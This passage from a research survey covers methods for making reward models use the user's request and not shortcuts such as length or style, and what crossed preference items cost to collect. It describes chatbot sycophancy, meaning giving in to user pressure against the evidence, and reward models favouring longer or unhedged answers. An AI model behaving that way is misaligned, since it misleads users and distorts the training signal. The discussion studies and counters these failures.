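*DynaCF*, published in June 2026, turns the shortcut test described earlier into a training method. It uses simple rules to edit the formatting and style of the winning response, then averages how much the edits change that response's lead. It adds a penalty when an edit reverses the preference. The larger the total, the less the comparison counts in training, down to a minimum of 10% of its normal weight. For example, if the lead is 2.0 and two edits reduce it to 1.8 and 1.6, the average change is 0.3 and the comparison keeps 70% of its weight.

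The timing of these measurements matters. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 69.0% after ordinary training on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models prefer substance to style. Measuring once before training lowered the score to 66.4%, while measuring throughout training raised it to 73.1%. Early measurements probably reduce the weight of the wrong comparisons because the reward model has not yet learned its shortcuts.

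| Model and test | Ordinary training | *DynaCF* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, RM-Bench hard items | 41.3% | 50.0% |
| 8 billion parameters, RM-Bench hard items | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 4 billion parameters, RewardBench | 83.2% | 85.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, RewardBench | 86.9% | 87.5% |

The largest gain, 8.7 points on hard items, raised the smaller model's accuracy from well below chance to exactly chance. The model had been picking worse responses because of their style, and the new training mostly stopped that without giving it a better way to choose.

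*DynaCF* could also give less weight to comparisons that the request decided. If a user asks for a bulleted list, removing the bullets makes the response worse, so its lead over the other response should shrink. The method would treat that shrinkage as a sign of a shortcut and reduce the comparison's weight.

### Comparing answers to different requests

Another proposal is to compare responses to different requests. Sun, Shen and Ton simulated this in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), using an existing reward model in place of human annotators. They produced two sets of 40,000 labels from the same kind of responses. In one set, each label compared two responses to the same request. In the other, each label compared responses to two requests paired at random. They trained reward models on each set, used them to pick the best of 500 responses,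 and scored the picks with the reward model that had supplied the labels. Training on comparisons across requests led to higher-scoring picks for most combinations of two datasets and six language models.

The main cause appears to be larger differences in quality. In the simulation, the chance of a correct label depends on the gap between the two true scores, following the Bradley-Terry formula. Labels are correct 62% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 88% of the time when it is 2. Sun and colleagues checked this by ranking ten responses to each request. When they compared the two middle responses, training on pairs from the same request often produced a reward model of little use, and comparing across requests helped a great deal. Comparing across requests lost most of its advantage when they
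 used the best and worst responses instead. Two responses chosen at random were about as close in quality as the two middle ones, so the problem is probably common.

The simulation treats scores for different requests as comparable, which ordinary reward model scores are not. People would instead have to judge whether a decent recipe is a better answer than a decent legal explanation. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) found in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* that people can do this, though they agree somewhat less often than when both responses answer the same request. On summaries, annotators agreed 69% of the time for the same request and 62% for different requests. On general questions, the figures were 70.1% and 68.8%. The researchers paid $720 for 2,000 human comparisons. The method works with a single response per request, and it can also rank two responses that both lost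 their original comparisons.

But neither study's design requires a scorer to use the request. Suppose one user asks how long to boil an egg and gets "About seven minutes, if you want the yolk just set." Another asks for a novel to read on a long flight and gets "Novel is good for flight the long one." The first response is clearly better, and a scorer can pick it without seeing either request. The general argument from response editing also applies, because each response still appears with only one request.

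Showing annotators the same response under two requests and asking which request it answers better is a small change that would close this gap. "Canberra" is a good answer to a question about the capital of Australia and a bad one to a question about the capital of New Zealand. A scorer that sees only the response gives "Canberra" the same score both times, so it can do no better than chance. Training on these comparisons would require scores to be comparable between requests, which would make the one-response, two-request test in Contrast Instructions fair.

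### Changing how the model learns from existing labels

Three methods keep the original preference labels and change how the model learns from them.

Mao and colleagues split the winner's lead in each comparison into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part, and use the prompt-free part to decide which comparisons to train on first. At each step, they estimate this part for a batch of comparisons and divide the batch into a low group and a high group. The model trains on the low group, while the high group returns to the pool to be considered again, up to a limited number of times. In the low group, the model either has little general preference between the responses or favours the loser, so training corrects a bias or teaches something about the request. In the high group, the model already favours the winner regardless of the request, so more training could strengthen a shortcut.

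The table gives average RewardBench accuracy over three runs after training on 300,000 standard comparisons.

| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Prioritised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Prioritising beat RRM by five points with both models and used no extra responses, although it needs extra scores under other requests. With Llama 3, the largest gains over ordinary training were on safety, from 0.67 to 0.81, and reasoning, from 0.78 to 0.89. The gain on reasoning is a little surprising, because accuracy is good under almost any request and so contributes to the prompt-free part. A method that always discarded comparisons with a large prompt-free lead would lose some useful information about accuracy. Returning those comparisons to the pool probably reduces this loss.

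Dou and colleagues train the reward model to pay more attention to the context. A language model marks which segments of the conversation matter for judging the response. The training loss then rewards higher average attention to those segments and penalises uneven attention, because the model could otherwise raise the average by concentrating on a few words. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on HH-RLHF and tested it on four sets of comparisons from other sources. Average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.7%, with gains of 1.6 to 2.4 points on each set. The advantage over WARM, a simpler existing method that averages several ordinary reward models, was small, as WARM reached 60.1%.

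Attention is only an indirect sign of influence, so a better check would be to delete or swap the context and see whether the new model's preferences change more than the old one's. Marking the relevant segments did seem to matter. In one comparison of trained chatbots on unfamiliar requests, the win rate over ordinary training was 65.1% when GPT-4o marked the relevant parts of the context and 62.8% when the loss covered all of it.

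Lu and colleagues try to recover the request from the response. They collected four responses to each of 20,000 requests and trained a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the request from a representation of any one response. The four responses differ in style, so the decoder should learn to ignore style. The decoder's error on a response then measures how poorly that response reflects its request. During reward model training, if the winner has the lower error, the model has to score it further above the loser to achieve the same loss. If the loser has the lower error, a smaller gap is enough.

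In tests, the decoder gave a good response a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. On preference data, it gave the winner a lower error than the loser 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the decoder adds something independent of human labels. It also means that the error barely helps predict which of two ordinary candidates people will prefer.

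On RewardBench, weighted by the number of comparisons in each category, the nine-billion-parameter model improved from 83.22% to 86.83%, while RRM scored 85.93%. With a two-billion-parameter model, RRM scored higher, at 75.51% against 74.54%. Another test used two long versions of the same answer, one of which drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary reward model preferred the version that stayed on topic 50.0% of the time, and the new one 64.2%. This test comes closer to measuring dependence on the request than one that involves spotting a randomly borrowed response, but it used only 100 original comparisons.

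Safety accuracy fell slightly, because a good refusal departs from what the request literally asks. Lu and colleagues switch the adjustment off when the winner's error is much higher than the loser's, which affects about 7% of the training data. The method may also favour responses that restate the question, since the request is easy to recover from them.

### Separating evidence from pressure

The method closest to a crossed item comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users regardless of the facts. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) varies two parts of a request independently: the evidence, which should change the answer, and social pressure, which should not. The evidence supports one answer in some versions of the request and the opposite answer in others. The pressure is either absent or set at one of three levels of claimed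 authority.

This matches the protocol for request editing, where one edit reverses the winner and a control edit does not. The hardest versions put the two in conflict. For example, a user who claims to be a leading expert insists that a treatment works, but the study quoted in the request found no effect. A model fails if it ignores the evidence or gives in to the user.

The researchers built 800 groups of such requests in mathematics, physics, politics and matters of opinion. For each body of evidence, they recorded the answer a model gave without pressure. They then trained chatbots with a reward made of five terms:

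- resistance to pressure, which compares the new answer with the one given without pressure
- faithfulness to the evidence
- active support for the opposite position when the evidence is reversed
- a penalty for vague agreement
- factual correctness, in mathematics and physics only

Removing one term at a time from a Llama 3.1 model's training objective mainly damaged the behaviour that term was meant to train. Without the first term, answers shifted about five times as much under pressure. Without the third, the difference between answers to opposite evidence fell from 0.42 to 0.24, on a scale where 1 means complete contradiction. A single overall quality score might not have distinguished these failures.

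These measurements use the same automatic comparison of answers as the reward, so part of the improvement follows directly from training on that reward. The paper also gives a negative value for a measure defined as an average probability, which suggests an error in the reported figures. An outside test, SycophancyEval, is more convincing. When the user suggested a wrong answer, a form of pressure absent from the training data, the rate of sycophancy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in five models, including a drop from 71.5% to 55.0% in Llama 3.1. Other kinds of sycophancy, such as accepting a misleading premise, did not decrease.

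Mohsin and colleagues trained chatbots directly instead of training a reward model on comparisons, but their design could still supply such comparisons. Researchers could take one response supporting each position and compare the two under each body of evidence, with and without added pressure. This would give two crossed items and their controls.

### Do the gains survive harder tests?

RewardBench gives each pair of responses only one request, so a higher score doesn't show whether a model uses the request better or has just stopped using a shortcut. Tests on unfamiliar data have the same limitation. Dou and colleagues' gain of about two points on those tests is also smaller than most of the gains on RewardBench.

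Selection and further training demand more of the reward model, because they favour responses that it overrates. The next table shows how often the resulting responses beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, after a statistical correction for length. In the rows marked DPO, the reward model chose the best and worst of several responses, and a chatbot was then trained on those pairs by direct preference optimisation.

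| Experiment | Ordinary reward model | RRM | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM paper, best of 8 | 36.9% | 47.7% | |
| RRM paper, best of 64 | 40.5% | 62.8% | |
| RRM paper, DPO | 33.5% | 52.5% | |
| Prioritised training, best of 4 | 33.2% | 35.3% | 38.5% |
| Prioritised training, best of 32 | 35.8% | 41.1% | 44.7% |
| Prioritised training, DPO | 30.5% | 39.5% | 40.6% |
| Request decoder, best of 8 | 48.3% | | 49.9% |

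RRM's gains increase when there are more responses to choose from. Prioritised training beats RRM by three to four points in selecting responses, but by only about one point in a trained chatbot. The request decoder's gain is small and disappears without the length correction, with both models scoring 41.0%.

Length accounts for much of the RRM result. In the DPO experiment, average responses shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, and the win rate rose by 19.0 points with the length correction but only 2.2 without it. Liu and colleagues also tested ODIN, an older method that separates length from the rest of the score and borrows no responses. ODIN's corrected win rate was 48.3%, a gain of 14.8 points, and it slightly outscored RRM on MT-Bench, 8.39 to 8.31. Leaving out RRM's tied comparisons made almost no difference, with a win rate of 51.7%. Most of the benefit to the chatbot could therefore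 have come from correcting the reward model's reliance on length, without any finer use of the request.

Dou and colleagues used full reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot keeps generating responses and learning from their scores. In comparisons on helpfulness with a chatbot trained using an ordinary reward model, theirs won 38%, lost 22% and tied the rest. On summaries, it won 62% and lost 29%. The larger margin on summaries fits the method's purpose, because nobody can judge a summary properly without reading the original text.

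Bansal and colleagues trained a chatbot directly on comparisons across requests, using labels from ChatGPT. Its win rate against reference responses was 5.2 points higher on summaries and 3.3 points higher on dialogue than that of a chatbot trained on the same number of ordinary comparisons. They used no separate reward model, so the result doesn't show how a reward model would use the request.

None of these studies compares its method with crossed items written by people. A fair experiment would give each team the same budget and start every reward model from the same base model and the same ordinary comparisons. One team would spend the rest of its budget on crossed items, while the others would use an automatic method and spend the money they saved on more ordinary comparisons. The models would then be tested on crossed items from different writers, with both responses on topic, and scored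 by how often they get both halves right.

The experiment should also combine crossed items with these methods, some of which could make crossed items more effective. If a model generally prefers response A to response B, the prompt-free part of the winner's lead is positive in the half that A wins and negative in the half that B wins. Prioritised training would then start with the half that B wins, where the model's general preference favours the losing response and only the request can correct it.

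## How much of this data is needed, and what does it cost?

None of the experiments described so far varied the share of crossed items in a reward model's training data, but a small calculation gives an idea of what the share can do. Suppose the two responses in every comparison differ in length, and the longer one wins a fraction q of the ordinary comparisons. A fraction c of all comparisons comes from complete crossed items. There the longer response wins under one request and loses under the other, so length marks the winner exactly half the time. Over the whole dataset, the longer response wins a fraction p of comparisons:

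p = c/2 + (1 − c)q

A scorer whose only input is which response is longer gives the longer response the same lead every time. The training loss is lowest when this lead equals ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of p. In the table, q is 80%.

| Share of comparisons from crossed items | How often the longer response wins | Lead that minimises the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 77% | 1.21 |
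| 25% | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 53% | 0.12 |

A few crossed items reduce the lead only slightly. They must make up 44% of the data to halve it, and the lead reaches zero only when no ordinary comparisons remain.

The formula assumes that length is the only feature the scorer uses, that every comparison counts equally, and that the scorer fits the mixture exactly. A real reward model uses many features, and its weight on length also depends on how well the other features explain the labels.

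A model may also learn to recognise crossed items and keep using the shortcut on ordinary ones. In an even mixture, the best single lead gives an average loss of 0.647. A model that can tell the two kinds of comparison apart, and uses length only on the ordinary ones, reaches 0.597 without learning anything about what users want. Drawing all requests from the same source, and all responses from the same models, makes the two kinds harder to tell apart. A team can test for this problem on held-out ordinary comparisons that the shorter response won. If accuracy on these doesn't rise, the model has probably kept the shortcut.

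About 60% of the comparisons in Pitis and colleagues' training mixture depended on the context. For that share, the formula gives a lead of 0.49. But the ordinary comparisons came with stock phrases such as "No context provided", so the model could easily have distinguished the two kinds. This may be one reason its accuracy without context barely changed.

Adding 26,666 comparisons from two other collections with criteria or system prompts left accuracy on RPR scenarios at 96.2% and raised accuracy on RewardBench with context only from 87.1% to 87.4%. For that seven-billion-parameter model and those tests, the original 34,000 comparisons seem to have been nearly enough.

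### What ordinary comparisons are for

Some qualities should count for or against a response to almost any request. For example, a response that insults the user or reveals a stranger's home address is worse for nearly everyone.

A model can't learn about such qualities from crossed items, because each response wins as often as it loses. The protocol for request editing also excludes responses with errors, so no response loses because of one.

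Training on crossed items can slightly reduce the credit a model gives for general qualities such as clarity. Suppose the plain and technical explanations of vaccines, A and B, each suit their own readers, but A is also a little clearer, so it deserves a small lead on average. If a model scores A 4 points above B under the plain request and 2 points below B under the technical one, its average loss is 0.073. Changing both gaps to 3 points lowers the loss to 0.049, so training tends to remove the credit for clarity. Ordinary comparisons in which the clearer response wins can restore it.

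Other safety judgements do depend on the request. If someone is locked out of their own house, the better response is instructions for opening the lock, but if they want to get into a neighbour's house, it is a refusal. A team could make these two requests and two responses into a crossed item.

The overall level of a request's scores matters when a developer filters a pool of responses to many requests. Neither kind of comparison sets that level, but ratings can. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on groups of four rated responses. Matching the model's average score for each request to the average human rating raised the mean rating of the selected responses by 0.12 on a 0-to-4 scale. A developer who plans to filter this way should keep some of the budget for ratings.

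### Does removing one shortcut strengthen another?

A reward model that can no longer rely on length may rely on something else. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in a chatbot in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word) in the response. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the strongest penalty.

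| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the chatbot stated, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues point out that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models score unhedged answers as confident.

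Length may also be related to sycophancy. One study examined 14,375 chatbot answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that answers taking the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for differences between chatbots and between posts. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although it made no significant difference in the study's own training runs.

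Ordinary benchmarks can't rule out this kind of substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always show whether a bias has gone or moved, even for someone who knows the true quality of every response. The evidence has to come from responses produced by optimising against the corrected reward model. They reviewed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported enough of this evidence.

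A low average correlation between score and length can hide a length bias within individual requests. On AlpacaEval, one published length correction cut the average correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 when the responses to all requests were pooled. Within individual requests, however, four leading reward models now favoured shorter responses, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

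These experiments didn't test crossed items. Unlike a length penalty, a complete crossed item balances every feature of the responses at once. In the mixture formula, a shortcut's advantage over 50% is multiplied by 1 − c, whether the shortcut is length, confidence or formatting. Crossed items are therefore less likely to move a bias from one feature to another.

The bias can still move to a combination of request and response, such as choosing the cautious answer whenever the user mentions a complication. Lamparth and colleagues' recommended check applies here too, so the team should use the new reward model to train at least two chatbots or select among their responses, then record the length, confidence and sycophancy of the responses along with their quality.

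### What one item costs

Kaushik and colleagues report the cost of human edits in unusual detail, though their figures date from 2019. In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes to revise a film review and four to revise a sentence in an SNLI pair. They earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification, and the whole study cost $10,778.14. An SNLI edit with three verifiers cost $1.10, or about $1.21 per accepted edit after allowing for the 9% of data that the researchers discarded. This excludes the researchers' time, and workers earned only $7.80 to $9.75 an hour for editing.

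Choosing between two responses usually takes longer than checking two short sentences. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds to compare two long responses to a difficult request. Having them also mark the passages they liked and disliked added only 9% to the time, so asking for a reason may add little to the cost. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers' median times for comparing two stories ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a lower range of 10 seconds to five minutes per comparison, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70.

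The next table shows the cost of the request-editing protocol, assuming $20 an hour, four minutes per judgement and five minutes per edit. The test version follows every step, while the training version drops the judgements of the original request and uses fewer people.

| Work | Test item | Training item |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the original winner and give a reason | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Write the reversing edit and the control edit | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
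| Judge the requests | 60 minutes (three requests, five people each) | 24 minutes (two requests, three people each) |
| Look for defects without seeing the request | 20 minutes (five people) | 4 minutes (one person) |
| Total time | 94 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Total cost | $31.33 | $14.00 |

Writing is a small part of the total. In the test version, people spend ten minutes writing and 84 minutes judging.

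If every edit works as intended and each annotator is right 85% of the time, 58% of test items pass when four of five annotators must agree, and 88% of training items pass when two of three must. At these pass rates, an accepted test item costs about $54 and an accepted training item about $16. Each training item supplies two comparisons, so a training comparison costs about $8.

An ordinary comparison with one judge costs $1.33 at the same rates, so a crossed comparison is about six times as expensive. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar estimate for an ordinary comparison, $1.30 to $1.55, based on the cost of a 2022 dataset.

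At that price, diluting a shortcut in a large existing dataset is rarely practical. A team with 100,000 ordinary comparisons would need 50,000 crossed items, costing about $790,000, to make an even mixture. Reaching a 10% share would cost about $88,000 and, according to the formula, would lower the lead only from 1.39 to 1.21. Counting each crossed item several times in training would raise the share for free, but the model might memorise the items.

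Experts cost far more. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 detailed scores of legal documents from practising lawyers for *JudgmentBench*. They valued the lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour, or about $48,500 in total, although much of it was unpaid. The comparisons took less than half as long as the scores, so each comparison was worth at most about $10.50, assuming the same mix of lawyers did both. At that price, the 21 judgements behind one test item would cost about $220, excluding the cost of writing any edits.

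### Reading less, but seeing fewer responses

Reusing the same two responses for both requests seems to reduce reading. Suppose each request has 50 words and each response has 300. Two separate comparisons contain two requests and four responses, which total 1,300 words, or 650 per comparison. A crossed item makes two comparisons from two requests and two responses, which total 700 words, or 350 per comparison.

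The saving occurs only if the same person judges both halves, which the protocol forbids. Each judge of a test item therefore reads 650 words, for a total of 9,750 words across the 15 judgements of the requests. The editor reads the responses only once but then has to think of an edit.

A compromise is to check items in two stages, as Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal did with edited questions about passages in *More Bang for Your Buck* (2020). Three workers first answered all the versions of a question together, which was quicker, and the researchers dropped questions that were unclear or that the passage couldn't answer. Workers then answered each remaining question on its own. For crossed items, a quick joint check could remove the obvious failures before the more expensive blind judgements.

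Reusing responses also reduces variety. Ten thousand ordinary comparisons contain 20,000 different responses, but 5,000 complete crossed items, which give the same number of comparisons, contain only 10,000. A reward model trained on the crossed items gets half as many examples of good and bad writing. The SNLI edits had a similar weakness.

Training on one random half of each item, as Pitis and colleagues did, restores the variety but doubles the cost per training comparison.

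### When is an edit cheaper than a new example?

Khashabi and colleagues studied how cheap an edit has to be to be worthwhile. Workers took about 4,000 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and added or removed at most four terms in each to flip its answer. This expanded the dataset to 17,000 questions.

The researchers then compared training sets of equal total cost. One set had only separate questions, each costing one unit. The other had groups of up to four versions of the same question, with each edit costing a fraction of a unit. The table shows what 1,500 units buys if every group has one original and three edits.

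| Cost of an edit, relative to a new question | Groups of four | Total questions |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 750 | 3,000 |
| 60% | 536 | 2,143 |
| 100% | 375 | 1,500 |

When an edit cost 60% as much as a new question, RoBERTa models trained on the groups were 9% more robust on questions that experts had edited than models trained on new questions alone. They also did 4.5% better on questions from another dataset and about as well on the original test. When the costs were equal, the two approaches performed about equally well. The researchers paid $0.20 per edit and assumed that a new question would cost $0.60, so by their estimate an edit cost a third as much as a new question, which was low enough to make editing clearly worthwhile.

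With preference data, an edit costs more than a new comparison. Users supply the requests for ordinary comparisons and language models supply the responses, so a new comparison needs only a judgement, while an edit needs writing and several judgements. Khashabi and colleagues assume the opposite, but acknowledge that their assumption may not hold when a supply of questions already exists.

Saving money is therefore a poor reason to collect crossed items, unless real requests are scarce, as in a specialist field or a language with few users. Otherwise, a crossed comparison is worth its price only if it improves the reward model about six times as much as an ordinary one. That is more plausible for a model that gives the request too little weight than for one that already uses it well.

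### Skill, help and fatigue

The price of an accepted item depends heavily on how often annotators are right. In *JudgmentBench*, a language model wrote documents at three intended levels of quality. When lawyers compared two of them, their judgements matched the intended order about 67% of the time, while their detailed scores matched it 54% of the time. If annotators of crossed items were also right 67% of the time, only one test item in ten would pass the rule of four votes out of five, and the price of an accepted item would rise from $54 to about $310. Some of the lawyers' apparent mistakes may have occurred because documents didn't come out at the intended level, but an edited request can also fail to come out as intended.

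Annotators who lack the necessary knowledge may also judge responses by how they look. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that someone who can't read code may judge it by style, and that a false statement is easy to miss in a long factual answer. In a crossed item, such a person may choose the technical-looking response whenever the request sounds technical. A team should therefore give items on code, medicine or law only to people who can find errors in the responses.

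Writing edits also takes skill, and *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) tested whether suggestions help. Workers edited one sentence in each of 200 pairs from MNLI to reverse its relation to the other. They did this either unaided or after seeing three sentences that a search program had retrieved as possible inspiration. The task paid $0.75 per example, with a target of at least $15 an hour.

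The edits written with suggestions were much more varied, scoring 0.09 on a measure of phrase overlap, compared with 0.31 for the others. They also changed more of the text, which isn't always desirable in a small edit.

But the two groups of editors were different. Crowd workers who saw the suggestions did poor work, so the researchers replaced them with computer science graduate students. The greater variety may have come from the students as much as from the suggestions. The crowd workers did poorly even though they had completed at least 1,000 approved tasks. The researchers hadn't given them a qualification test and note that complex tasks often need substantial training. A team collecting crossed items should pay people for practice edits and give feedback before using their work.

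Quality can also fall during a project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests that they were paying less attention. Working speed and tweet length did not explain the fall.

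The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The longest gaps came in the later batches, which overlapped with tests and the end of the semester, so the study can't separate fatigue from busy schedules or changing standards. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that the students sometimes worked together.

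In the post-study survey for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, four of seven readers reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one said fatigue would have changed their judgements and two said "maybe". Perhaps fewer readers reported fatigue because comparing stories is more interesting than labelling tweets, and some may not have noticed their own lapses.

For crossed items, it makes sense to work in short batches and calculate agreement for each batch, because an average over the whole project would hide a decline, as the overall figure of 0.76 did for the tweets. The team can also repeat a few items in later batches and watch for annotators who keep choosing the response on the same side of the screen.

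The budget should also allow for unusable judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgements, about 16%, because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other unusual behaviour.

### Machine drafts with human checks

Language models can write crossed items much more cheaply than people. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that 10,000 tokens cost about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro and at most $0.0025 with a model run on one's own hardware. A crowd-sourced label from three people cost £0.41 in the same study.

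Pitis and colleagues started with 42,000 requests and ended with 11,167 items, a yield of 27%, because many drafts failed. If a team pays $0.36 to draft each item and $0.36 to have a model review it, each surviving item costs about $2.70 at that yield, or $1.35 for each of its two comparisons. One human judgement of an ordinary comparison costs about as much as one of these comparisons. A newer model would probably produce fewer failed drafts than GPT-4 Turbo did in 2024.

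The saving disappears if people then check every item, since judging is the main expense. Checking a sample is cheaper. Having three people judge both requests for each of 200 items takes 80 hours and costs $1,600. If 10% of the sample is wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 6% and 14%. A team that finds too many errors can improve the instructions and draft again before buying more.

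When people do check every item, they should judge the reversing edit first, because that is where an item is most likely to fail. Under the four-out-of-five rule, an item fails as soon as two people disagree with the intended label. Judging can stop there, so a bad draft can take eight minutes of judging instead of an hour.

The acceptable error rate depends on how the data is used. About 40% of the machine-made edits in *CORE* had the wrong label, yet adding them to the training data improved a classifier's results on several outside tests. For film reviews, accuracy on a separate set of short reviews was 90.8% with the machine's edits, 88.2% with human edits and 84.6% with neither. On the IMDb contrast set, human edits did better, with 86.7% accuracy against 84.6% for the machine's. Dixit and colleagues attribute the gains to the greater variety of the machine's edits. But a wrong label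 in a crossed item trains the reward model to reverse a preference for no reason, so this use may not tolerate as many errors.

Banerjee and colleagues trained chatbots on ordinary comparisons, using equal budgets for human data and for data that open models wrote and labelled at $0.01 to $0.02 per comparison. Machine data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. On helpfulness, human data caught up only at $13,000, and for only two of three models. On summaries, it never caught up. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

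This result suggests that cheap data soon stop helping when one model writes everything and another labels it, so a team drafting crossed items should use several models to write them. It doesn't show that human labels are worse, because the two kinds of data also differed in their requests and responses. A language model also graded the chatbots, which may have favoured data that another model had labelled. The experiment included no crossed items or separately trained reward models.

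In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons, and an automatic process guided by their judgements curated tens of millions more. Its developers attribute most of the improvement to the human-verified comparisons, which made up only a few percent of the final data. Crossed items could be produced in a similar way, using a few thousand human-checked examples to show the drafting models what a natural edit looks like.

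Test items are the best use of expensive human work, because they should not share the patterns of the model that drafts the training items. The test set also doesn't need to be large. With 500 items, a consistency score near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and at $54 per accepted item the set would cost about $27,000.
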